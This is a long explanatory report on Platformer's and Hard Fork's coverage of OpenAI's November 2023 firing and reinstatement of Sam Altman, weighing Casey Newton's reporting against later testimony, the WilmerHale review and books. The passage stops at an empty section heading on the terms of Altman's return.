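# Platformer's reporting on the firing and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI, November 2023

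## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and what did Platformer publish about it?

Platformer is a subscription newsletter about technology companies. Casey Newton founded it in October 2020, after a long stint as Silicon Valley editor of The Verge, a technology news site. Platformer describes its subject as "the intersection of tech and democracy". In autumn 2023, Newton wrote in Platformer that the free edition had 155,355 subscribers and that around 95 percent of his audience paid nothing. He had two staff members: Zoë Schiffer, the managing editor, and Lindsey Choo, a part-timer who had just joined to help with the daily list of links. The newsletter had become known over the previous year for Newton and Schiffer's scoops about Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Newton also hosted Hard Fork, a weekly New York Times podcast, with the Times columnist Kevin Roose from 2022 until the show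 ended in August 2026.

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he had his job back. Newton covered the crisis while it was news in two newsletter issues and three podcast episodes. Only one of the five consists mainly of his own reporting.

### Who controlled OpenAI

Six people could fire the head of a company worth as much as $90 billion because its founders had set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. Newton recounted that decision in his Platformer column of 20 November, *OpenAI's alignment problem*. The founders had also considered a government project and an ordinary venture-backed startup. They saw no way to get the first going, and they did not want a single for-profit company to own the superintelligence they hoped to build. They hoped a nonprofit would stay "unencumbered by profit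 incentives", and they set out to raise $1 billion for it.

Training large language models turned out to cost more than that. Four years later, OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit to raise money from investors. Newton compared the arrangement to the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that owns the corporation handling revenue from the Firefox browser.

The nonprofit's directors therefore controlled the whole organization. They owed their duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do) benefits all of humanity. They had no comparable duty to investors. Newton wrote that the board's job was "explicitly to ignore any concerns about money in favor of safe AI development".

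Microsoft was the largest of those investors, with about $13 billion committed, but it had no seat on the board. Press accounts differed on what it had bought. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) wrote that Microsoft owned shares in the for-profit arm. In December 2023 the Financial Times reported, in an article listed by the essayist Gwern, that OpenAI had quietly clarified that Microsoft held no equity, though it stood to make large profits. On either account, Microsoft was a minority investor and could not block the firing of a chief executive.

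Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who ran strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Newton pointed out that Toner and McCauley had both worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour and was an early funder of research on AI risk.

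Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to fire Altman. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Four votes were a majority only because the board had shrunk from nine members to six earlier in 2023, when the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the venture capitalist Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left.

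The seats stayed empty because the remaining directors could not agree on who should fill them. The New York Times reported this during the crisis. In *22nd November 2023*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) called the article the first he had seen with "a glimmer of an explanation". Newton's sources told him the same a few days later.

### The five days

- Friday 17 November: Around noon in California the board fired Altman on a video call. OpenAI's public statement, which the blog page *Archive for November 17, 2023* (2023) reproduces, gave the reason that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The same statement took the chairmanship away from Brockman but kept him on as an employee. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers went with him.
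- Saturday 18 November: Investors pressed the board to take Altman back. The directors agreed in principle to resign and let him return, then let the deadline for doing so pass.
- Sunday 19 November: Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The talks failed. That night the board appointed Emmett Shear, formerly chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, to run the company.
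- Monday 20 November: Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, along with other OpenAI employees. The news briefs alongside The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge* put this at 12:17 a.m. Pacific time. By 6:49 a.m. there was a staff letter, in which employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever had signed it. By 9:33 a.m. investors were again hoping for Altman's return.
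- Tuesday 21 November: Late in the evening, when it was already Wednesday on the East Coast, OpenAI announced a deal to bring Altman back. The new board had three members: D'Angelo, the former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers.

Newton reported that more than 95 percent of employees had signed the staff letter by mid-afternoon on Monday. A day later, Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported at least 725 signatures out of about 770 employees, which is 94 percent. The final count was 745, or 97 percent.

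### What Newton put out

The podcast came first, with Newton and Roose recording Hard Fork's *Emergency Pod* (2023) on the Friday night. The feed dates it 18 November. It is a 21-minute conversation between two reporters who do not yet know what has happened. The episode notes describe Silicon Valley insiders as scrambling to learn why the board had acted so abruptly.

The second episode, The New York Times' *Mayhem at OpenAI + Our Interview With Sam Altman* (2023), came out on Monday 20 November and lasts 94 minutes. The hosts discuss the weekend's events, then play an interview with Altman from the week before. The episode notes describe him as "the former chief executive of OpenAI", which was out of date within two days. The third, Hard Fork's *(Yet Another) Emergency Pod* (2023), followed on 22 November and covers his return in 14 minutes. The interview takes up nearly an hour of the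 second episode, so the three episodes together contain a little over an hour of discussion of the crisis itself.

Newton's column for Monday 20 November is analysis, written quickly while Altman was still set to join Microsoft. It misspells Sutskever's name twice, and the next day Newton corrected a line that had implied OpenAI actually raised its $1 billion. Most of the facts come from public statements or other newsrooms. He credits The Atlantic for the account of why OpenAI launched ChatGPT when it did, and Semafor and Bloomberg for Altman's plans for a venture fund and a chip company. Newton added a modest amount of his own reporting. He emailed Toner, who declined to comment, and a former employee described OpenAI to him as "a money incinerator". He acknowledged that, three days and several official explanations after the firing, he still could not tell his readers why the board had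 done it.

A week later he had something of his own. For Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*, which he published on 27 November, Newton spent several days talking to "sources close to OpenAI and its board". The issue opens with a few paragraphs of commentary and then sets out five pieces of news:

- The board moved quickly so that Altman would not get wind of the plan.
- Altman's side had at first demanded that every director resign.
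- The old board had already talked to Bret Taylor about a seat.
- The board never received a letter about Q*, an OpenAI research project on mathematical reasoning that some reports had linked to the firing.
- The board never received an anonymous letter attacking Altman and Brockman that Musk had circulated on X.

Newton named nobody and did not say how many people he had spoken to. Four of the five items concern what the directors wanted, discussed or had received, which suggests that at least one source was a director or knew the directors' thinking well. Such a source may have favored the board, which matters where the report puts the board's conduct in a better light than other coverage did. The same issue carried a sponsored notice for an online panel on AI and elections, co-hosted by the Georgetown center where Toner worked. Nothing suggests that the notice affected the reporting, but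 Newton did not mention the connection.

Platformer's list of back issues appears to show no other issue about the crisis from November or December 2023, and none about it by Schiffer. Between the two OpenAI pieces, Platformer published *Why one AI executive quit his job to protest creators' rights*, an interview about copyright with a former vice president of the AI company Stability AI. Schiffer seems to have conducted it. The list shows nine more issues between 27 November and the Christmas break, including one announcing Schiffer's book about Musk and Twitter. The December issues cover Google's Gemini model, an antitrust verdict against Google, child safety on Facebook and the return of Alex Jones to X, among other things. Schiffer shares the byline on one about Amazon's workplace chatbot Q, which is unrelated to Q*.

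The last of the nine, Platformer's *14 predictions about 2024*, does mention the affair. Reviewing his forecasts for 2023, Newton admitted that he had not foreseen Altman losing his job "for unspecified reasons" and regaining it after a near-mutiny. So in mid-December, nearly three weeks after his own report, he still regarded the reasons as unspecified.

### What access he had

Newton knew people on both sides of the dispute before it began. In Los Angeles on 27 September 2023, he moderated a panel on AI ethics at the Code Conference, an annual technology industry event. His guests were Toner and Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Pivot released the recording on 25 October as *AI Ethics at Code 2023* (2023), with notes that mention Toner's Georgetown job but not her seat on OpenAI's board.

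In his November 20 column, Newton wrote that he had asked Toner whether she would really use her power as a board member to stop OpenAI's work on AGI if the circumstances called for it. She demurred. He blamed himself for clumsily wording the question as if she might close the whole company, and the conversation moved on. The column somewhat overstates Toner's power, since she had one vote in six, but the question was a good one. Fifty-one days later, she and three colleagues used the board's authority in a way that nearly closed the company.

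Newton ran into Altman a few days before OpenAI's developer conference in early November, and Altman suggested they talk about the long-term future of AI. Newton and Roose interviewed him on Wednesday 15 November, two days before the firing. They asked about copyright, open-source development, building AI responsibly and avoiding the worst outcomes. A possible dismissal did not come up. The interview is a useful record of how Altman talked about his company when he had no reason to defend his job.

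The Times benefited from the interview's timing. It reran the conversation on 24 November as The Daily's *'Hard Fork': An Interview With Sam Altman* (2023), and the three episodes later became a finalist in the ongoing audio series category of the Online Journalism Awards. In the award entry, Online Journalism Awards' *Mayhem at OpenAI*, the show's own team promoted the series as "reporting from the inside of Open AI" and said the interview showed how far the firing caught Altman off guard. The claim about Altman is fair, but "reporting from the inside" is generous, since Newton still could not explain the firing in his column on the day of the second episode.

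Other newsrooms broke most of the story. The Verge reported on Saturday that the board was discussing Altman's return, and on Tuesday that he had secured it. Bloomberg and The Information covered the pressure from Microsoft and the venture capital firms, and The Wall Street Journal reported on outsiders being considered for the new board. Newton was open about this, telling readers in the November 27 report that The Information had "really done outstanding work on the whole OpenAI story".

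## Why did the board fire Altman, and did Platformer's account hold up?

The four directors fired Altman because they had stopped believing what he told them. Toner and Sutskever have both testified to this, the law firm that investigated the firing reached much the same conclusion, and the board gave roughly the same reason when it announced the firing. Newton did not find the announcement convincing in November 2023 and looked for a more definite reason. Some of his guesses were good, but he missed the main document in the case and the person who supplied most of its contents.

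### The official explanations

On the Friday night, Newton had little information beyond the board's statement and Brockman's resignation. He reasoned on Hard Fork that if Brockman was willing to quit over the firing, the dispute was probably about OpenAI and not about some personal scandal of Altman's. That inference was sound. His leading guess was that the dispute concerned financial entanglements, an idea he developed three days later.

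By then there were four explanations from people at OpenAI, and Newton set them side by side in his Platformer column of 20 November:

- The board had written that Altman's lack of candor was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities".
- Sutskever had told an all-hands meeting that the removal was necessary to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits everyone. Some employees took him to mean that Altman was moving too fast.
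- Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had told employees that the cause was not malfeasance, nor anything to do with finances, business, safety, security or privacy. He called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board".
- Shear had posted on X that the board did not act over "any specific disagreement on safety". He did not say what the reason was.

Newton thought the combined effect was "to all but exonerate Altman". He reasoned that nobody would drive out such a successful chief executive over "some unspecified miscommunications", so there had to be another reason.

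That reading replaced the board's version with Lightcap's. The directors had made the serious charge that Altman was not honest with them. Lightcap, who had no vote on the matter, called this a communication problem, which sounds like nobody's fault. In Newton's defense, the board gave no examples, and without them it is hard to tell dishonesty from a misunderstanding.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". It found that the cause was a loss of trust, not product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or anything Altman had told investors, customers or business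 partners. So Lightcap was right about most of what he ruled out, and Shear's denial stands. The employees who took Sutskever's remark as a complaint about speed were apparently wrong, and Newton was apparently wrong to name the pace of development as one of the two tensions behind the crisis.

OpenAI wrote that summary itself, and WilmerHale's client was the board that had just taken Altman back. Outsiders cannot check the firm's reasoning, because it never put its report in writing. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who published a long investigation of Altman in The New Yorker in April 2026, established this and discussed the review with Newton and Roose in Hard Fork's *Anthropic's Cybersecurity Shock Wave* (2026). One of the two directors who oversaw the review told Farrow and Marantz that a written report was not needed. The central finding is still credible, because Toner, who has no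 reason to flatter the new board, gives the same reason for the firing.

### The directors' complaints

Toner supplied the missing examples in May 2024, in an interview on the podcast The TED AI Show. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported her main charge that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. She said the directors had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. By her account, Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. She said he also gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures on several occasions.

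In October 2023, Toner and her co-authors published a paper that portrayed Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. She said that Altman responded by lying to other directors to push her off the board, while they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him.

Toner did not claim that any one of these episodes was decisive, and she said Altman had an innocuous explanation each time. In video testimony at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she again said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behavior concerning "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

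Altman and his defenders have responded to several of these points. Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. This weakens the Twitter complaint. They also wrote that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". OpenAI says Altman held the startup fund in name only and had no financial interest in it. Altman told the court that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest.

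Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish a paper like Toner's, and that at one point he had supported asking her to leave. Altman was therefore not alone in wanting her gone, even among the directors who later voted to fire him. His testimony does not settle whether Altman lied to other directors about the matter.

Toner's safety complaint was that the board could not rely on what Altman told it about safety reviews. A board can object to that without disagreeing with its chief executive about how cautious the company should be, so her complaint doesn't necessarily conflict with what Shear and WilmerHale said.

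### Altman's outside ventures

On 20 November, Newton himself suggested that Altman's other ventures might have motivated the board. Altman was launching Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyeballs. He was also raising a venture fund and seeking billions of dollars to start a chip company. Newton acknowledged that Silicon Valley tolerates executives with more than one company, as it did when Steve Jobs had roles at both Apple and Pixar and Jack Dorsey ran both Twitter and Square. But OpenAI had a public mission to develop AI cautiously, and a for-profit chip company might speed AI up considerably. "The conflict seems obvious", Newton wrote, even before asking what Altman had told the board about these plans, and when.

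The last part of that held up best. Toner's complaint about the startup fund concerns a financial interest, and what Altman told the board about it and when. Newton described the same kind of grievance, but no one has shown that it involved the ventures he named. Toner's examples don't include Worldcoin, the chip company or the new fund. The closest match in the known passages of Sutskever's memo is a secondhand claim that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman used to run, had pushed him out for, among other things, "starting lots of new projects". Altman denies that Y Combinator pushed him out, though Farrow and Marantz said their reporting pointed the other way.

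### The Q* letter and the letter Musk posted

Reuters published a more dramatic explanation on 22 November 2023. It reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Reuters relied on two sources and had not seen the letter. The Information reported that the project, Q*, had worried some staff, who thought OpenAI lacked the safeguards to commercialize such advanced models. Together, the two stories suggested that the directors had fired Altman because they had learned of something frightening in the lab, which many people were ready to believe.

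Newton wrote in Platformer on 27 November that the board "never received any such letter about Q*". A person familiar with the matter had already told The Verge the same thing on the day of the Reuters story, adding that research progress played no part in the firing. Both reports contradicted Reuters, but outsiders cannot tell whether Newton and The Verge had spoken to the same person.

Musk circulated the anonymous letter with the comment that its concerns seemed worth investigating. The letter, supposedly written by OpenAI staff, had appeared briefly on the code-hosting site GitHub. It accused Altman and Brockman of "a disturbing pattern of deceit and manipulation". Newton found it short on specifics and wrote that he had been told the board never received it.

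Reporters write "I'm told" when they believe something but did not witness it. Readers can infer that at least one person told Newton this and that he trusted that person enough to print it. They can't tell how many sources he had, whether those sources had first-hand knowledge, whose side they were on, or whether he saw any documents. He used the firmer "I can report" for the claim about the Q* letter. Both claims are negatives, which are hard to establish. A director who could vouch for his or her own inbox would still have to ask the other directors before vouching for the whole board.

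Later evidence supports Newton on Q*. Toner disputed the idea that a technical advance had frightened the board, and WilmerHale ruled out both safety and the pace of development as reasons. It is still unknown whether some researchers wrote a letter that never reached the directors. The board could have known about Q* even if Newton's denial is correct, because half its members worked at OpenAI, including the chief scientist, who would hardly have needed a letter to learn about a research project.

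Newton also denied that the board had received an anonymous letter alleging deceit by Altman and Brockman. No later testimony has contradicted this either, but the denial was misleading, though Newton probably could not have known that. The board had instead received two signed-off memos from its own chief scientist, one about each man. Newton's sources either did not tell him about the memos or told him on terms that kept him from reporting them.

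### Sutskever's part

Newton wrote on 20 November that, by some accounts, Sutskever had "spearheaded the effort" to remove Altman. He then suggested that Sutskever had changed his mind after having "some time to read the room".

The first of these claims has held up well. Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces part of his testimony. Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, though he would not call this planning because it was not feasible until 2023. He was waiting for a time when "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which came after several directors left. Newton had noticed in his column that the board tilted away from corporate interests after Hoffman left, but he did not know that one of the remaining directors had been waiting for such a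 shift.

Sutskever discussed Altman with Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. One or more of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked him for supporting screenshots. He produced a 52-page memo, accusing Altman on the first page of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it only to those three directors, using a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to shut the discussions down. When asked what action he had thought appropriate, he said that it was termination.

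He confirmed most of this at the trial on 11 May 2026. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. The deposition, however, supports only a year of thinking about it. By that account, he assembled the memo only after the independent directors asked for it.

Accounts conflicted for a while over whether Sutskever approached the other directors or they approached him. In March 2024 his lawyer told The New York Times that it was false that Sutskever had approached the board. Toner testified in 2026 that Sutskever reached out to her with his concerns, and that this was a starting point for the decision. Her sworn account deserves more weight than a lawyer's statement to a newspaper, and it fits what Sutskever said about a conversation with her over Altman's management.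 "Spearheaded" may still be a little strong, since the other three directors asked for the evidence and cast three of the four votes.

Newton's line about reading the room is less fair. He was right that the staff's reaction changed Sutskever's course. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, and at the trial he said that he signed the staff letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. But "changed his mind" suggests that Sutskever had stopped believing the charges. He evidently still believed them, though he no longer thought removing Altman was worth the loss of OpenAI. In 2026 he stood by the charges and told the court that Altman's behavior was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI.

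Sutskever may have had other reasons. Over the weekend the remaining directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he was "very unhappy" about it. He also owned a stake in OpenAI, worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial. He testified that he had not been worried about losing it in November 2023, which nobody can verify. But the stake makes his evidence against Altman more credible, because he was damaging the reputation of a company he partly owned.

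### Murati's screenshots

Most of the screenshots in the memo, and possibly all of them, came from Mira Murati. Neither of Newton's two November columns mentions her.

The best account of Murati's part comes from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who conducted more than 250 interviews for *The Optimist*, her book about Altman and OpenAI. Hagey told Newton and Roose in Hard Fork's *Tech Stock Shock + Solving the Mystery of OpenAI's "Blip"* (2025) that Murati complained Altman would say whatever it took to get what he wanted and, if that failed, would undermine the person in his way. In one example, Altman told Murati that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, an improved version of OpenAI's main model, did not need to go before a safety board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. She asked the company's top lawyer, who replied that he had not said that.

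Hagey thought Murati would say she had expected the directors to get Altman an executive coach. The directors told her she would be interim chief executive and took her acceptance as support for the firing. If Hagey is right, they misjudged their most important witness, who did not realize they would use her complaints as grounds for firing Altman.

In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer exploited the memo's weaknesses. Sutskever had not asked the company's top lawyer about GPT-4 Turbo. He did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had got the claim about Y Combinator from Murati, who got it from Lightcap, and he never checked it with Lightcap. He also had not checked a claim that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. Asked why not, he said it had not occurred to him. He told the lawyer he had since learned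 "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

Sutskever also had a personal grievance. Hagey traced it to 2021, when he started a team to work on reasoning models and a rival researcher, Jakub Pachocki, started another. The teams merged, and Pachocki ended up in charge. Altman later told both men that they could set the company's research direction. When OpenAI's lawyer asked how Altman had lied in this episode, Sutskever said that Altman had told the two of them conflicting things about how the company would be run. Some people would call that lying, while others would say a manager was avoiding a fight.

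This shows that the board acted on a file that nobody had checked. WilmerHale criticized the board for firing Altman without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. The charges could still be true, since the directors had dealt with Altman themselves and Toner's examples do not depend on Murati.

### What Newton made of it later

Newton opened the April 2025 interview with Hagey by saying that the board's phrase about candor had never satisfied him. He listed what he now understood it to mean: the silence about ChatGPT, the startup fund, improvements to GPT-4 that had not been properly tested, and an apparent attempt to deceive one director about another. Toner had publicly made much the same complaints ten months earlier. The details were new, especially those about the roles Sutskever and Murati had played.

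In 2023 Newton had thought the official explanations all but cleared Altman, but now he treated the complaint about candor as a list of specific grievances. Platformer's *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI* reflects the same change and credits a new book with "the most thorough explanation to date". In the interview, neither host revisited what Newton had written about Sutskever, though one described Sutskever and Murati as people who got what they wanted and immediately felt out of their depth. Newton also told listeners that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

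When one of the hosts asked Hagey whether the board should have fired Altman, she answered "probably not", because none of the incidents was a firing offense in itself, and she said the investigation had found the same. WilmerHale's published conclusion is less favorable to Altman. The firm found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", but also that the board had acted within its broad discretion, which allows it to dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts.

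The New Yorker investigation a year later added documents and named witnesses but no decisive incident. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz's description of the memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic: "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". On Hard Fork, the two reporters said there was no smoking gun and that the complaints made sense only when laid out together. They also found that some Silicon Valley stories about Altman were inflated or seemed untrue, and that intermediaries for Musk were spreading unsubstantiated material. One host said everyone who looks into Altman comes back with essentially the same story. The other disagreed because he knew thoughtful people who admired Altman.

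Under the headline of its column on the new book, Platformer asked whether it would have mattered if people had known the reasons at the time. Farrow and Marantz had a partial answer. Several prominent investors had given Altman the benefit of the doubt in November 2023, when little was known, but some now said they might not have if they had known what they had since learned.

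## How did Platformer explain the staff revolt, Microsoft's part and Altman's return?

In November 2023 Newton thought the board had hastily fired a popular chief executive, given almost no reasons, and faced employees who no longer thought of OpenAI as a nonprofit. In 2024 he added that the employees stood to make millions. Later evidence supports most of this, though the employees' financial stake and Microsoft's job offer both mattered more than readers of his two November issues would have guessed.

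### The board's haste

On November 27, Newton wrote that the directors felt pressure to act as soon as they knew they had a majority. They expected Altman to "muster enormous resources" to keep his job, and they wanted to move before he heard about the plan. In their hurry, they did not prepare for what would follow, starting with the employees' "utter incredulity". Newton concluded that by moving quickly, the board had managed to fire Altman before he could stop it, but had also "created the conditions for his return".

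The directors have since said much the same about their motive. In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), Toner said they were sure Altman would "pull out all the stops" if he suspected what was coming, so they told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers. They told Murati only the night before that she would run the company, according to court files that GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed in early 2026. Sutskever testified in 2025 that the process was rushed, and blamed the directors' inexperience.

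The board's next move looks improvised. That weekend the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that the talks ended quickly because Anthropic saw practical obstacles, though he did not know what they were. One was probably Microsoft's right to approve any merger, which GeekWire found in the company's 2019 investment terms.

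The directors had also failed to win their own executives' support. At one meeting, Murati and others gave them 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, or else the executive team would quit, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Keach Hagey's reporting. Sutskever testified that, at a meeting, the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would go against its mission. As he remembered it, Toner answered that it would be consistent with the mission. Her answer was defensible in principle, because the directors had a duty to the mission, but it was a disastrous one to give people who were trying to save their company. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but said these were not.

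Haste explains less than Newton thought, though. By Toner's account, the directors had discussed the matter "very intensively" for several weeks before they acted, which was long enough to write down some examples of Altman's conduct without telling anyone else about the plan. The need for secrecy kept them from sounding out the staff or consulting Microsoft, but it doesn't explain why they still had so little to say on the Saturday, when the plan was no longer secret.

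### Why the staff signed

In the first press reports on Monday 20 November, the staff letter had more than 500 signatures. By early evening in New York, Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* that more than 700 of 770 employees had signed, close to Newton's 95 percent and the final count of 745.

The employees told the board that its directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", and wanted them all to resign after appointing two new lead independent directors. The employees' threat was slightly softer than most summaries of it. As quoted in 6abc's *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*, the signers said they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, though they added that they would do so "imminently" if the board refused.

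In his Platformer column the same day, Newton attributed the revolt to Altman's popularity and the nonprofit's obscurity. Altman was well liked inside the company and had become "a kind of roving AI diplomat" outside it. ChatGPT's success had made the nonprofit "an afterthought" to employees. Newton also thought that Altman and his allies had cleverly coordinated their posts on X, so that he came across as a deposed elected leader whom the public was about to return to office.

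He concluded that the board could not have beaten Altman, however well it had explained itself. A week later he wrote that "their silence doomed them". These judgments contradict each other, because if the board was bound to lose whatever it said, its silence made no difference.

The first one has some merit. Murati and Sutskever knew the complaints against Altman better than almost anyone, and both signed the letter. They plainly didn't sign out of confidence in him, and their signatures suggest that by Monday a full explanation would not have been enough. An explanation on Friday, before people believed the company might collapse, could have done more.

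Neither November issue mentions what the employees stood to lose. But Fortune (2023) reported on the Monday that a tender offer was under way, in which the venture firm Thrive Capital and possibly others would buy employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion. The offer was due to end in early December, no money had changed hands, and without Altman the deal was "as good as dead".

Newton looked back on the five days in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, which Platformer published in June 2024. He wrote that the vast majority of employees had turned out to prefer working at "a more traditional startup", partly because its commercial prospects would make their equity worth millions.

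What employees told Business Insider after the crisis supports his point about the money. Sohail summarizes their comments in *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*. Base salaries typically started at $300,000, with an equity package worth $2 million over four years. One employee said Altman was not the best chief executive, but that millions of dollars were at stake. Some said they had felt pressure to sign.

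The claim that employees preferred a traditional startup is weaker, because signing the letter did not mean stating that preference. Toner said that people inside the company heard early on that the only options were Altman's immediate return, with a new board of his choosing, or the company's destruction. She thought this was false but understood why it worked, since some employees were about to make a lot of money and others loved their team or cared about the work. Given those options, even someone who cared only about the nonprofit's mission could have signed if they thought a ruined OpenAI would not help the mission.

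Toner also said that the press had underreported "how scared people are to go against Sam". She said employees had seen him retaliate against critics. Once colleagues began calling for his return, she said, those who had had terrible experiences with him found it very hard to object, because he might win and make their lives miserable. Toner was one of the people who fired Altman, and her account is difficult to check because anyone who signed out of fear has a reason to keep quiet about it. Fear probably explains the lack of open dissent better than it explains hundreds of signatures in a single day. There is better evidence that employees wanted to save the company and their own stakes in it, and for most of them both were reasons to sign.

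### Microsoft's job offer

Newton's own sources told him that Nadella had spent a lot of time with Altman in the week before the firing and had seen no sign of trouble. Newton relied on other reporters for the detail that Microsoft got about one minute's notice. The court files show that Murati called Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman, which still left Microsoft no real chance to object. Scott wrote to colleagues that Murati sounded "like she had been run over by a truck".

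In the November 20 column, Newton described Microsoft as a minority investor "swooping in" to give Altman and Brockman a research division. He did not discuss how this affected the balance of power between the board and the staff, and he left Microsoft out of his November 27 account of why Altman returned. That is a serious gap, because the job offer made the staff's threat to resign believable.

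A mass resignation is usually hard to organise because many people cannot afford to leave, and each has to worry that the others will back out. Microsoft promised every OpenAI employee a job at the same pay and under the same leaders, and the employees cited this promise in their letter. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, made a rival offer to match the pay of anyone who joined him. The directors therefore had to consider that they might be left running a company with almost no staff. Fortune (2023) argued on 24 November that Nadella had "shrewdly forced the board's hand" in this way.

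For a while, the directors were prepared to test whether employees would really quit, according to a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations cited in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Investors were also pressuring them, and one told the paper that legal action could come the next day.

The staff's threat to leave for Microsoft may well have been a bluff. A current employee told Business Insider that nobody wanted to work there and called it the slowest of the big companies. Microsoft had promised only verbally to match their pay, and another employee doubted that it would make up for the equity people would lose.

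Microsoft was more serious about hiring OpenAI's staff than those employees assumed. By Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared the papers to create a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to file them on Monday morning. The company estimated that taking on the staff would cost about $25 billion, including their pay and unvested equity.

Nadella gave his account at the trial on 11 May 2026. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he called OpenAI's handling of the firing "amateur city". He thought a director should have contacted him first, as head of OpenAI's largest investor, and said he could not get clear reasons from the board afterwards. He feared that employees would leave en masse, and he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

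Wang (2026) reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that he also denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman, and described Microsoft's role as an effort to stabilize OpenAI. The denial may be literally true. In an earlier deposition, he had said that hiring Altman's team was "definitely not my preferred thing", only better than losing them to competitors. But Microsoft didn't need to demand anything, because its offer to employ everyone who left put more pressure on the directors than a demand from an investor without a board seat could have.

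Microsoft then helped to choose the directors' successors, which Newton did not report in either issue. On Tuesday 21 November, Altman discussed candidates by text message with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. GeekWire reported most of the names in May 2026, from an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit:

- Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. Nadella opposed her too.
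- Nadella also opposed Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He testified that both candidates had ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI.
- Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation. She joined the board in March 2024.
- Smith worried about Summers, whom he called smart but "so mercurial". Summers got a seat anyway.

Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started these discussions, and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Summers's case supports the second point, since Microsoft did not have the last word. Still, Altman was asking Microsoft's executives whether they could "live with" the people who would supervise him. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a safety background, Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors with "the right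 sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up".

### The terms of Altman's return

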